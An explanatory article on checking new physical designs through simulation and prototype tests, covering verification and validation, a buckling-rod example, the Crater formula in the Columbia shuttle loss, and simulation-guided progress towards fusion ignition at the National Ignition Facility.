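# Checking new physical designs by simulation and prototype test

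## What simulations and prototypes can show about a new design

A new bridge, engine, reactor or engineered organism has no service record, so before people rely on it, its designers have to decide whether it will do what is required without unacceptable harm. Any procedure for deciding this counts as checking the design. The designers can use a program called a simulator to compute how it would behave, or they can build and test an example of it, called a prototype. Most projects do both, and simulate first because simulating costs less than building.

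Engineers rely on simulation more than they used to. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) attribute this mainly to competition, which makes companies want to spend less time and money on hardware tests. They also list events that nobody can test in full, such as the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant's containment building or a transport accident involving a nuclear weapon. Simulation supplies much of the evidence that anyone will ever have about such events.

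### What a simulator computes

A simulator works from equations for the physics. For a loaded structure or a moving fluid, the core equations state that mass, momentum and energy are conserved. The momentum equation for a beam includes the stress inside the material, but the conservation laws don't determine how much stress a given stretch produces, which differs between steel and rubber. The modeller supplies that relation as a separate rule, usually fitted to measurements. A fluid simulator needs a similar rule for turbulence. The modeller also specifies the shape, where it is held, the forces on it and its initial state.

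For most real shapes, these equations cannot be solved by hand, so the program divides the shape into a mesh of small elements. It replaces the smooth equations with a very large set of algebraic ones that link each element to its neighbours, then solves them to find the displacement, stress or temperature at every point. Smaller elements bring the result closer to the exact solution but take longer to compute.

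A simulation's result can be wrong because the program has a bug, the mesh is too coarse, the equations leave something out, or the analyst put the load in the wrong place. Engineers look for these faults in different ways.

### Code verification and validation

Code verification means showing that a program solves its equations correctly, whether or not they are the right equations. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, describe the usual method, called manufactured solutions. The tester makes up an answer, such as a smooth pattern of displacements, uses the equations to work out which loads would produce it, and runs the program with those loads. As the mesh gets finer, the program's output should approach the made-up answer at the rate that theory predicts. For many common methods, halving the element size should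 cut the error to a quarter. If the error shrinks more slowly, there may be a bug. The made-up answer need not be physically sensible, because the test only checks how well the program solves the equations.

The exact answer to a real problem is unknown, so analysts have to estimate the numerical error by refining the mesh or by solving the problem a second way (solution verification). Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) did both in *MechFoundry*. They computed how 47 everyday and engineering objects deform under load, once with their own solver and again with conventional finite elements. The median disagreement in displacement was around 5 to 7% and fell to about 3% on a finer mesh, but the disagreement exceeded 10% for 10 of the objects against at least one comparison mesh. These figures measure how closely two programs agree on the same equations, and physical tests are still needed to check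 whether the real objects deform as computed.

That second kind of comparison, called validation, measures how far a simulator's results are from experimental results. Oberkampf and colleagues quote the engineer Patrick Roache on how it differs from verification: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics." Verification has to come first, because a faulty program may match an experiment by luck if two errors cancel. Oberkampf and colleagues also use the word validation narrowly, to mean only measuring the disagreement. Deciding whether the disagreement is small enough for the purpose is a separate step.

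Most simulators contain constants that modellers adjusted until the output matched a set of measurements, so a good match with those same measurements is weak evidence. A prediction made before the experiment is much stronger evidence. Oberkampf and colleagues call such a prediction gold, and agreement after the fact "merely brass at best".

Checking a simulation program and its equations never finishes, because no number of good cases can prove them right, though one bad case is enough to prove them wrong. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) therefore rejects the plain statement that a model is "validated". A defensible statement specifies the quantity predicted, the accuracy, and the conditions over which the claim holds.

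### The validation domain

A simulator's validation domain is the range of conditions over which someone has compared it with experiments. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, Oberkampf describes each experiment as a point in a space whose many dimensions include temperature, pressure, material properties, geometry and loads. The domain is the region those points span. An engineer who has run tests at room temperature, 400 and 800 degrees Fahrenheit has measured the simulator's error at those three temperatures but not at 600, which is also inside the domain.

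At 600, the engineer runs the simulator again on the same equations instead of interpolating between the test results, and assumes that the simulator's error is about the same size as at the neighbouring points. Model error, the difference between what a simulator predicts for a design and what the built design does, comes largely from approximations, such as assuming that deflections stay small or that a flow stays smooth. An approximation that is nearly true at 400 and at 800 is usually nearly true in between. NAFEMS presents this as an assumption, and it can fail. Accuracy differs from one tested point to the next, and it may change quickly where a smooth flow turns turbulent. Analysts with enough data fit a surface through the measured errors, add the uncertainty of the experiments, and set their margins from that.

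The National Research Council uses falling balls to show how a new case can lie inside the tested domain and still differ from the cases tested. Experimenters drop a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 m, and want to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 m. The height is outside the tested range. On a chart of radius against density, the softball lies in the triangle between the other three balls, but it differs from them in ways the chart leaves out, such as the smoothness of its surface. The Council says that how to allow for such differences is an unsolved problem.

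Most engineering stays well within the tested conditions. Oberkampf and colleagues say the conditions of use only partly overlap the tested ones for new car structures in crashes and for probes entering another planet's atmosphere. They think there is no overlap for many systems whose failure would be very serious.

### From component to whole system

Testing a complete aircraft or missile is too expensive to do often, so engineers spread their tests across several levels, from components to subsystems to the whole system. Oberkampf and colleagues use a hypersonic cruise missile as an example. The lowest level consists of simple experiments that each isolate one piece of physics, such as smooth high-speed flow over a plain body. Experiments at the next level combine effects, such as turbulent flow over a coating that wears away in the heat. Higher levels test the missile's actual thermal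 protection, then the airframe, then the complete missile. Experimenters can control the conditions and measure precisely at the lower levels, but mostly cannot at the top. Oberkampf and colleagues call a true validation experiment on a complex complete system extremely difficult, if not impossible.

Unlike less complete checks, a test of the complete prototype includes all the physics that matters under the test conditions, even physics that nobody thought to put into the equations. But it covers only those conditions and the particular prototype tested.

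The ladder depends on the idea that confidence in the parts adds up to confidence in the whole. Oberkampf and colleagues acknowledge that this is linear thinking and that it becomes less reliable when the parts interact strongly. Success on one rung is good evidence about the next for smooth flow or rigid moving bodies, but often very weak evidence for turbulent combustion or fracture.

### How far is too far

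Engineers have no accepted measure of how far a prediction lies from the tested points, and no accepted limit beyond which they should stop relying on the simulator, though both would be useful. Oberkampf and colleagues said so in 2003, pointing out that "near" has no clear meaning in a space that nobody can fully define. Two years later Romero, also from Sandia, suggested in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* that such a measure would have to compare how quickly a model needs retuning as conditions change with how far the prediction reaches. He knew of no way to quantify this comparison, and concluded that nobody can guarantee accuracy outside the tested conditions. NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain* still reports no single metric.

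The distance between a new case and the tested ones may be the wrong measure of whether a model can be trusted. The National Research Council warns that a model may omit a physical effect that hardly mattered in the tests but decides the outcome in the new case. In its falling-ball example, a model with gravity but no air resistance predicts the bowling ball's drop times quite well, so experimenters who had dropped nothing else would have no reason to doubt it. But the model fails for the basketball and the baseball.

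Weather forecasters avoid the problem because they can test their methods repeatedly. In the Council's data for Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of next-day high temperatures fell within 6°F of the official forecast, compared with 14°F for predicting that tomorrow will be like today. A year of such comparisons shows which method is better, even if no one understands why, but a new design has no such record.

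Some extrapolation is still reasonable. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) grant that agreement with tests implies nothing, by itself, about untested conditions. They propose examining the rules inside the simulator separately. Conservation of momentum is not in doubt for a bridge of a new shape. The rule for how steel stretches is less certain, but engineers can test it on small samples. If each uncertain rule is used only within the range where it was tested, the simulator as a whole may be used for conditions where it was not. This seems to be the best argument for trusting a simulator about an untried design, but it holds only if the equations include every effect that matters.

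The argument is harder to make for a surrogate (a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulator) that has no physical laws built in. Some learned models attach an error estimate to each prediction, but these estimates may not supply the missing warning signal. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) tested several such methods on a toy problem. The estimates were about right within the range of the training data, but none stayed fully reliable outside it.

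Engineers can organize their judgement of a simulation by rating the maturity of the simulation effort, using the scheme in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007). According to NAFEMS, engineering programmes increasingly use this scheme to record how far a prediction lies from the data and what risk is left. Jakeman and colleagues (2025) write that the final acceptance of a model still rests on subjective criteria that the people concerned have to agree on.

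### A rod that is too thin

A small example shows the main ways checking a design can go wrong. A steel rod 1 m long, pinned so that both ends can turn, must carry a compressive load of 10 kN along its length, roughly the weight of a small car. The designer's simulator is a single formula that divides the load by the cross-sectional area and requires the result to stay below 250 MPa, the stress at which this steel starts to yield. The formula permits an area of 40 mm², or a diameter of 7.1 mm. Suppose that testers have checked the formula by crushing rods 5 cm long. It passed, because a 7.1 mm rod of that length does carry about 10 kN. It would also pass code verification, because the division is easy to program correctly.

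A long thin rod fails differently. It bows sideways and folds up, at a load far below the one that would crush it. This is buckling, and the formula omits it. Leonhard Euler's formula for the collapse load P of a pinned rod is

P = π²EI / L², with I = πd⁴ / 64

where E is the stiffness of the steel (200 GPa), L the length and d the diameter. For the 7.1 mm rod this gives about 250 N, a fortieth of the load it has to carry. Holding 10 kN takes a diameter of about 17.9 mm and six times as much steel, before any safety margin. For the 5 cm test pieces, Euler's formula gives about 100 kN, ten times the crushing load, so the tests could hardly have shown any trace of buckling.

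The designer has simulated a metre-long rod, although nobody had compared the simulator's results with experiments on rods of that length. This is easy to miss until someone mentions length, because the strength formula does not include it and a chart of load against diameter shows the rod among the tested ones.

An optimizer, meaning any procedure that proposes many designs and keeps those that score best, makes failure from this weakness almost certain. A designer who picks 20 mm out of habit gets a sound rod and never learns that the formula is wrong, but an optimizer set to save metal returns 7.1 mm every time. Each thinner rod scores better, and the formula is wrong about every diameter from 7.1 up to 17.9 mm, so the search ends at the rod for which the formula is most wrong. Reaching a high score because the simulator is wrong about the design, with or without intent, is called exploiting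 model error. Even a simulator without this kind of error tends to overrate the winning design, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

A bench test would settle the matter in minutes. Someone puts the rod in a press and slowly raises the load until the rod bows, at around 250 N, and only the rod is lost. If the first test takes place under an occupied building, the rod's failure may kill people. A rod can always be bench tested, but some designs can't be, because the hazard appears only in the complete, working thing, so testing for it requires building something dangerous.

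These difficulties are old, but they have become pressing because AI agents now propose engineering designs and score them by simulation far faster than anyone can build and test the results. Luo and colleagues' agent went from an object's name to a solved load case in 6.5 minutes on average, for about $1.30, and their system can then reshape the object. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that reshapes a stent. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports commercial agents for chips and structural analysis, with the approval steps left to people. Luo and colleagues point out that software agents work well partly because a compiler or test suite catches their mistakes, and that there is no equivalent check on the choice of supports, loads and materials.

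## The shuttle Columbia and a damage model used outside its tests

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Over the following week, engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which testers had checked only against impacts of far smaller debris. They concluded that the shuttle could return safely. On 1 February, during re-entry, hot air entered the wing through a breach in its leading edge and melted the aluminium inside. Columbia broke up and its seven astronauts died.

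The foam might have hit either of two parts of the wing, each with its own kind of heat protection. Light, brittle tiles covered the underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard carbon composite, formed the leading edge. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so the engineers had to assess both.

### The Crater formula

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers wrote the first version of Crater in 1966, during the Apollo programme, to estimate the pits that micrometeoroids leave in a spacecraft. They adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. Until Columbia's last flight they used it mainly on launch days, to judge whether ice falling from the tank could do harm. The formula gives the depth p to which a piece of debris penetrates a tile:

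p = 0.0195 × d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3) × ρP^0.27 / (ρT^(1/6) × ST^(1/4))

Here L, d and ρP are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of the debris's speed that points straight into the tile, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. ST and ρT are the tile's compressive strength and density, and 0.0195 is a constant fitted to test results.

If the debris keeps its proportions, L/d stays the same and the depth is proportional to the diameter, so a piece twice as large in every direction goes twice as deep. If only the diameter doubles, the depth increases by a little under half. Both results assume that V* stays the same, but in tests larger pieces broke the coating at lower speeds.

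In the engineers' briefing slides, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003) considered a piece of foam 20 inches long and 6 inches across, hitting the tile at 720 feet per second and an angle of 10 degrees. At that angle, only about 125 feet per second of the speed is directed into the tile. Their test figures put V* at 542 feet per second for a piece of 0.11 cubic inches and at 208 for one of 3 cubic inches. They extended the trend to 1,920 cubic inches, which gave a V* of 33 feet per second, and Crater then predicted a hole 3.37 inches deep. With the V* of the largest test piece, Crater would have predicted no damage, so the prediction depended on a value of V* that nobody had measured.

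### Checking the inputs one at a time

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the inputs with the ranges that Crater's developers had tested or approved. The table gives the main ones.

| Quantity | Tested or approved range | Columbia analysis | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | up to 810 ft/s | about 700 ft/s | yes |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 lb per cubic foot | yes |
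| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches | no, 3 times the limit |
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches | no, 400 times the limit |

An analyst who checked only the first three rows would have found nothing wrong. The ratio of length to diameter doesn't show scale, because a splinter of foam 1 inch long and 0.3 inches across has the same ratio as the block that hit Columbia. Foam has about the same density at any size, and the debris speed was ordinary. A case can pass several range checks and still lie far outside the tests if it differs in something the checks don't measure.

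Even the two failed checks give very different impressions. The foam was three times over the limit by diameter, which sounds moderate, but 400 times over by volume. The engineers assumed a larger block and put the volume figure at 640 times. The impressions differ because there is no accepted measure of how far a case lies from the tested ones.

The steel rod in the earlier example was too long for a formula that didn't include length. Crater does include diameter, and the engineers knew they were outside its limits. Parker and colleagues wrote on a slide that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". They still used the formula, since it was quick and Boeing and NASA had not approved the more detailed impact simulators, because comparing those with tests would have taken too long.

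The engineers also could not defend the extrapolation in the way Oliver and colleagues propose, because Crater is itself an uncertain rule, largely fitted to data, and they were using it outside its tested range.

### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Crater predicted alarming damage to the tiles. Parker and colleagues listed nine combinations of location and tile type, and in six of them the predicted hole was deeper than the tile. The worst was 4.7 inches deep in a tile less than 3 inches thick. Taken literally, these results meant that the foam had exposed the wing's aluminium skin.

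The engineers had two reasons for not taking Crater's predictions literally. First, Crater leaves out the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. This was a sensible argument, although nobody had tested the layer against such a large block of foam. Second, in small tests Crater had predicted deeper holes than testers found, and sometimes damage where there was none. The engineers expected it to be conservative about Columbia's foam too, meaning that it would err on the safe side by overestimating the damage.

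A bias measured inside the validation domain (the tested range) may not persist outside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formula predicts a depth equal to the debris diameter d, while the true depth is 0.5 × d^1.5, with both in inches. At 1 inch, the formula predicts twice the true depth. At 2 inches, the edge of the tested range, it predicts 2 inches when the true depth is 1.4, so it is conservative in every test. The two curves cross at 4 inches. At 6 inches, the formula predicts 6 inches when the true depth is about 7.3, and a user who lowers the prediction to correct for the known bias makes the error worse.

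The engineers had evidence from one earlier impact by a large block of foam. On flight STS-50, similar foam had probably left a gouge half an inch deep, and Crater calculated a depth of 0.53 inches for that impact. The engineers had to estimate the speed and angle, so the match proves little, but it did not support the idea that Crater overestimates damage from large debris. The result was also very sensitive to the angle, since an impact only 2 degrees steeper tripled the calculated depth to 1.6 inches.

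The engineers were probably right about the tiles. When the Board's testers later fired foam at tiles on a landing gear door, they saw insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees, and the angles in the engineers' tile analysis were all between 6 and 13. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an independent analysis, James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute found that a tile starts to break when the pressure on it exceeds its crushing strength, and that this pressure depends on the speed directed into the surface. In his simulations, a one-inch cube of foam at 700 feet per second left a tile intact at 15 degrees and dug a crater at 23. The damage threshold in the landing gear tests was consistent with the one from much smaller projectiles, so the engineers' V* of 33 feet per second seems to have been far too low. That error was on the safe side,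 but the engineers could not have known this from the tests they had.

### The leading edge

The engineers used a similar formula for the carbon panels, calibrated in 1984 by firing pieces of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. The formula was meant to help designers choose how thick to make the panels, and at the time people considered ice the only realistic threat to them. There were no test data for foam hitting a panel.

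Parker and colleagues predicted that debris travelling at 720 feet per second would cause damage 0.18 inches deep at an impact angle of 10 degrees, 0.23 inches at 15 degrees and 0.28 inches at 20 degrees. A panel is nominally 0.233 inches thick, so by this formula debris would go through it at angles steeper than about 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths produced one scenario in which it hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees. By interpolation, the predicted depth at that angle is about 0.29 inches, a quarter more than the thickness of the panel.

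The engineers judged that the panel would survive, because foam is softer and less dense than ice, but they did not calculate how much difference this would make. Their comparison with ice also ignored the size of the foam block, which weighed more than 20 times as much as one of the ice projectiles even though foam has roughly a twenty-fourth of the density of ice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analysed the panels further, and the team concentrated on the tiles. A long-standing belief that foam could not hurt the panels may have contributed.

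This was the more serious mistake. With the tiles, the engineers had at least seen the formula overpredict damage from foam. With the panels, they dismissed a warning from the only formula available because of an untested qualitative argument.

### The impact test of July 2003

After the accident, the Board had foam fired at real panels with a gas gun at the Southwest Research Institute. Panels were scarce, and the testers could use each one only once because they are brittle. They first set up the equipment with fibreglass panels. In the first test on a carbon panel, taken from the shuttle Discovery, the foam opened a crack 5.5 inches long. The panel's rib failed at a lower stress than the investigators' modern simulation had predicted, so even a detailed simulator needed correcting with test results.

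On 7 July the testers fired a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) foam block at a panel from Atlantis that had flown 26 missions. The block hit at 777 feet per second (237 metres per second) and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that the size of the hole surprised the testers. Wreckage and sensor data already pointed to a breach in panel 8 of the left wing, and the test showed that foam could have caused it.

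The test did not repeat the accident exactly. The foam struck at 25.1 degrees, steeper than the 21 degrees in the engineers' scenario, partly because the testers added 3 degrees to make up for the spin their gun could not give the block. They also turned the block so that a full edge hit the panel, rather than a corner as in the first test. Investigators thought the hole was larger than the one made in flight, but within the range that would fit the other evidence. The result refutes the belief that foam could not break a panel, which had made the qualitative argument seem safe, but it doesn't show what would have happened at exactly 21 degrees.

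NASA could have run such a test years earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no one had tested tiles with large debris because people did not believe such debris could ever hit the shuttle. Yet blocks of foam from the same part of the tank had come off on several earlier flights. During the investigation, a NASA working group still wanted to use the new tests to validate Crater. The Board recommended replacing Crater with physics-based simulators and validating those.

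### A vehicle already in flight

Columbia was an existing vehicle on its 28th flight, and the engineers had a few days to assess its damage, with no chance to alter the wing. They could have inspected the wing, though, which the designer of an unbuilt machine cannot do. They wanted military images of it in orbit, which might have settled whether there was a hole without any use of Crater. No optimizer chose the foam, so any error in the formula was bad luck rather than the result of a search that favored such errors.

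The same mistake in reasoning can nevertheless undermine checks of new designs. In both situations, someone uses a simulator on a case unlike any in its tests and assumes it will be as accurate, or as conservative, as it was before. The risk may be greater for new designs, because they are often larger, hotter or faster than anything tested.

Both the formula and NASA's organisation contributed to the loss of Columbia, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the organisation as much weight as the foam. Managers turned down the requests for images, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures they needed. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work to Houston, and nobody consulted its more experienced analysts in California. The engineers titled a slide with the claim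 that the test data indicated "conservatism", and noted at the bottom how much the foam differed from what had been tested. For the Board's report, Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The engineers' 40-minute briefing was reduced to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. The speaker mentioned large uncertainties, but the chair was mainly interested in hearing that the flight was safe. A better formula might have made little difference, because the managers had already settled on that answer.

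### What NASA requires now

NASA responded with a standard for simulations, issued in interim form in 2006 and in full in 2008. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), requires users to validate a simulator, record its validation domain, and compare each proposed use with the permitted ones. They must then either stay inside those limits or attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results.

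A report to decision makers must also include an estimate of the uncertainty, or a clear statement that none is available. It must give the qualifications of the people who ran the simulation, so Columbia's managers would have learned that the analyst was inexperienced.

The standard sets no minimum level of credibility for simulations, and NASA leaves decision makers to judge how much influence the results should have. A programme is bound by the standard only if its own directives adopt it, and officials can approve changes to the standard's requirements. NASA (2026) has added guidance for artificial intelligence models to a handbook on applying the standard.

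The engineers in 2003 had already met part of the requirement for a warning. Their slide identified the limit and gave both volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, but they did not explain how the difference affected the result. An honest explanation would have stated that nobody knew whether Crater overestimated or underestimated the damage from a block that size, which would have contradicted the slide's title.

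## Fusion ignition, where simulations promised too much and repeated tests corrected them

The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, began its fusion experiments in 2009. Simulations predicted that its targets would ignite, meaning they would release at least as much fusion energy as the laser delivered to them. None did until December 2022. During those years the physicists, unlike Columbia's engineers, could fire a shot, see how far off the prediction was, change the design and fire again.

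A failed shot endangers nobody outside the building. The 2012 targets held about 0.17 mg of fuel, and fusing all of it would release roughly 57 MJ, the energy of about 14 kg of TNT. The mass of the fuel sets this limit, so it holds even if the simulations are badly wrong. The neutrons and radioactive tritium still require shielding and containment, but planning for them didn't require an accurate forecast of the yield.

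### How a target works

The fuel consists of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In the first targets, it formed a layer of ice inside a hollow plastic capsule about 2 mm across. The capsule hung in the middle of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The laser's 192 beams enter the cylinder through holes at its ends and heat the walls, which give off x-rays. The x-rays blast away the outer part of the capsule, and the recoil drives the rest inward at hundreds of kilometres per second. A small hot spot forms at the centre, where the hydrogen nuclei fuse. Only the fuel's inertia holds it together, which is why the method is called inertial fusion.

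Each reaction releases a helium nucleus, called an alpha particle, and alpha particles that stop in the fuel heat it further. This self-heating makes the yield climb steeply once the compression is good enough. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012) puts the turning point at 8 to 10 kJ of fusion energy from compression alone. Above that, self-heating supplies more than half of the total, and at 1 MJ it supplies about 99%. An implosion that is a few times too weak can therefore release hundreds of times less energy than planned.

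Compression also magnifies any unevenness. The early design shrank the capsule's radius about 45-fold, from 1.1 mm to about 0.024 mm. If one side travels 1% farther than the other, the difference is about 0.011 mm, nearly half the final radius.

### What the simulators had been compared with

The physicists relied mainly on two simulators, Lasnex and HYDRA, which they had compared with more than three decades of experiments on earlier lasers. Those experiments used almost 100 times less energy. The completion report acknowledges that the experiments did not cover the full range of sizes, times, temperatures and densities that ignition requires.

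Physicists tested some of the simulators' rules separately, as Oliver and colleagues propose. At the Omega laser in Rochester, New York, they compressed frozen deuterium and tritium and measured the fuel's areal density (its density times its thickness). The results agreed well with simulation, which was good evidence for the rule on how the fuel compresses. The rules for the plastic shell and for laser light passing through hot gas later proved much less reliable.

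Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) reviewed the ignition plans in *NIF Ignition*, a report for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. They noted that the expected performance rested on computer simulation and that nobody had achieved fusion burn in a laboratory. Simulations of the design at that time gave ignition with 1 MJ of laser energy, but small changes in a few calculated parameters would prevent it. The reviewers thought success in 2010 possible but unlikely, and warned of "unknown-unknowns" that only experiments could reveal.

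The laboratory planned to use the simulators to choose a first design, then correct the simulators as data came in. It did not expect them to get every detail right, but their predictions were still too optimistic. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), a summary of outside experts' views for the US Department of Energy, reports that the best simulators had predicted that the targets then in use would ignite, or at least show substantial self-heating.

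### The shortfall

The campaign ended in September 2012. According to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, about half of its three years went on installing and qualifying equipment, which left less time for ignition experiments. The best shots released about 2.5 kJ, while the laser routinely delivered 1.45 to 1.8 MJ. The pressure in the hot spot reached about 140 billion atmospheres, but ignition needed about 350 billion. The laser performed very well, and Crandall's reviewers did not blame it for the shortfall.

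The areal density of the compressed fuel rose from 35% to 85% of the intended value as the team retimed the laser pulse and evened out the x-rays. Much of this tuning used simplified targets, such as capsules that held gas instead of ice and shrank only half as much. Success with these targets did not carry over to the complete implosion. *Progress towards ignition on the National Ignition Facility* (2013) reports that the team reached 80 to 90% of most design values, but not all in the same shot.

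The team also corrected the simulations. *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012) describes how they adjusted the simulated x-rays, reducing them by about 15% at the peak of the pulse, until the simulated shell moved as the real one did. The corrected simulations matched much of the data on the hot spot's size, shape and temperature, but they typically gave twice the real density and too high a yield, by a factor of 3 to 5 according to the 2012 paper and 3 to 10 according to the 2013 paper.

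The laboratory found the corrections to its simulators quite effective for predicting what to change in the next shots, but Crandall's reviewers thought the gap between simulation and experiment left the simulators "of limited utility" for choosing experiments. Both views fit part of the evidence, because the corrections helped with quantities the team could measure and tune directly, such as timing and speed, but the yield depended on defects that nobody could yet see well.

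### What went wrong in the implosions

Part of the problem arose before the x-rays reached the capsule. Hot gas in the cylinder scatters laser light, and beams that cross in it exchange energy. The simulations handled these effects only approximately, and the National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) called the treatment "poorly validated". Lindl and colleagues list a built-in model of the energy exchange between beams among the improvements made after experiments began.

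The simulations included mixing from the start, but the designers underestimated it. When a light material pushes on a dense one, small ripples at the boundary grow, and in a capsule they can carry plastic into the fuel and cool it. The designers had expected to burn the shell down to 0.28 mg before this mattered, but in the experiments, yields collapsed once less than about 0.40 mg was left. A shell has to lose mass to gain speed, so this limit kept the best implosions near 300 km per second, when the goal was 370.

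The implosions were also lopsided. Neutron detectors suggested that cold fuel was piling up at the capsule's poles, even in shots where the hot spot looked round. The simulations could model uneven x-rays, but the team had judged symmetry mostly by the hot spot's shape.

The most important omission seems to have been the tent, a thin plastic film that held the capsule in place. Crandall's summary mentions the 10-micrometre-wide tube used to fill the capsule as a possible source of unevenness, but not the tent. *Indirect drive ignition at the National Ignition Facility* later concluded that ripples seeded mainly by the tent had severely degraded the implosions of 2009 to 2012.

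In *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments*, Clark (2015) worked out how much each defect had reduced the performance of one shot from March 2012. The table uses figures from that work, as reproduced in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023).

| Defects in the simulation | Neutrons (trillions) | Multiple of the measured number |
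|---|---|---|
| None, perfectly round implosion | 33,000 | 79 |
| Surface roughness only | about 6,600 | 16 |
| Uneven x-rays only | 3,900 | 9 |
| Tent only | 2,200 | 5 |
| All together, in two dimensions | 1,100 | 2.6 |
| All together, in three dimensions | 600 | 1.4 |
| Measured | 420 | 1 |

The first row is much further from the measurement than the factor of 3 to 10 above, probably because it includes self-heating that the earlier comparisons left out. Individually, the three defects cut the yield by factors of 5, 8 and 15. These multiply to 600, but the two-dimensional simulation with all the defects gives a factor of only 30. Simulating in three dimensions nearly halves the yield again. Nobody could have found the total by studying each defect separately. Clark ran these simulations after the shot, so the close match in the sixth row was not a prediction.

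### Redesign by experiment

The first successful change was a stronger start to the laser pulse, called a high foot, which slows the growth of ripples but makes the fuel harder to compress. Edwards (2014) shows the shrinkage in radius falling from about 45-fold to 35-fold, and says the goal was an implosion that the team understood and that performed close to simulation. The team had moved the design towards conditions that existing simulators could handle, instead of waiting for better ones.

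The yield rose tenfold, and self-heating more than doubled the energy from compression. In Clark's simulation of a high-foot shot, the tent alone cut the yield by a factor of 5 instead of 15. Uneven x-rays now cut the yield the most, by a factor of 20.

Later designs dealt with that problem. The main steps, according to Kustowski and colleagues, were diamond capsules, less gas in the cylinder, a shorter laser pulse, and then larger capsules. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 MJ from 1.9 MJ of laser energy. Repeats of the same design released less, because small differences between capsules and between laser pulses had large effects.

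By then, forecasts from outside the laboratory had become too pessimistic. In July 2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* put current estimates of the laser energy needed for ignition at roughly 5 to 10 MJ. In September the laboratory raised its laser energy to 2.05 MJ, and the extra energy could drive a thicker capsule. Simulations with HYDRA had suggested to the lead designer, Annie Kritcher, that this would keep the hot spot cleaner. On 5 December a target with a thicker capsule released 3.15 MJ.

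That comparison counts only the energy of the laser light reaching the target, and the laser uses far more electrical energy than that. Yields have since risen well above that of the first success, and a shot in April 2025 set a record of 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light.

### The forecast for the 2022 shot

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that a team combining simulation with machine learning showed the laboratory's leaders a forecast a few days before the December shot. The forecast put the chance of ignition at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design.

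Kustowski and colleagues began with simulations of the capsule alone, using eight inputs to describe the x-rays and the defects that are hard to observe, such as mixing. They ran about 30,000 of these simulations and trained a surrogate model on the results, because the next step required about a million evaluations. In that step, they looked for inputs that would reproduce the measured yield, temperature, size, shape and timing of the August 2021 shot and its repeats. More than one combination can fit a shot, so the result is a range of plausible defects. Pooling the shots showed how much the defects vary between attempts to repeat the same design.

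The team then ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the surrogate to fit them, and fed in the same spread of defects. In symbols, let S(x, d) be the simulated yield of design x with defects d, and let p(d) be the distribution of defects inferred from the old shots. For a new design x′ and laser energy E,

chance of ignition = probability that S(x′, d) > E, with d drawn from p(d)

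The press reported a higher figure. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives a probability above 70%, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives 74%. The paper's abstract describes this as a prediction made before the experiment. But Kelli Humbird, one of its authors, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70%. The leaders therefore saw a figure of about 50% in 2022, and only that figure counts as a forecast. Kustowski and colleagues give 48% for the December shot and 7% for the August 2021 design, so the estimate for the older design depended heavily on the version of the model.

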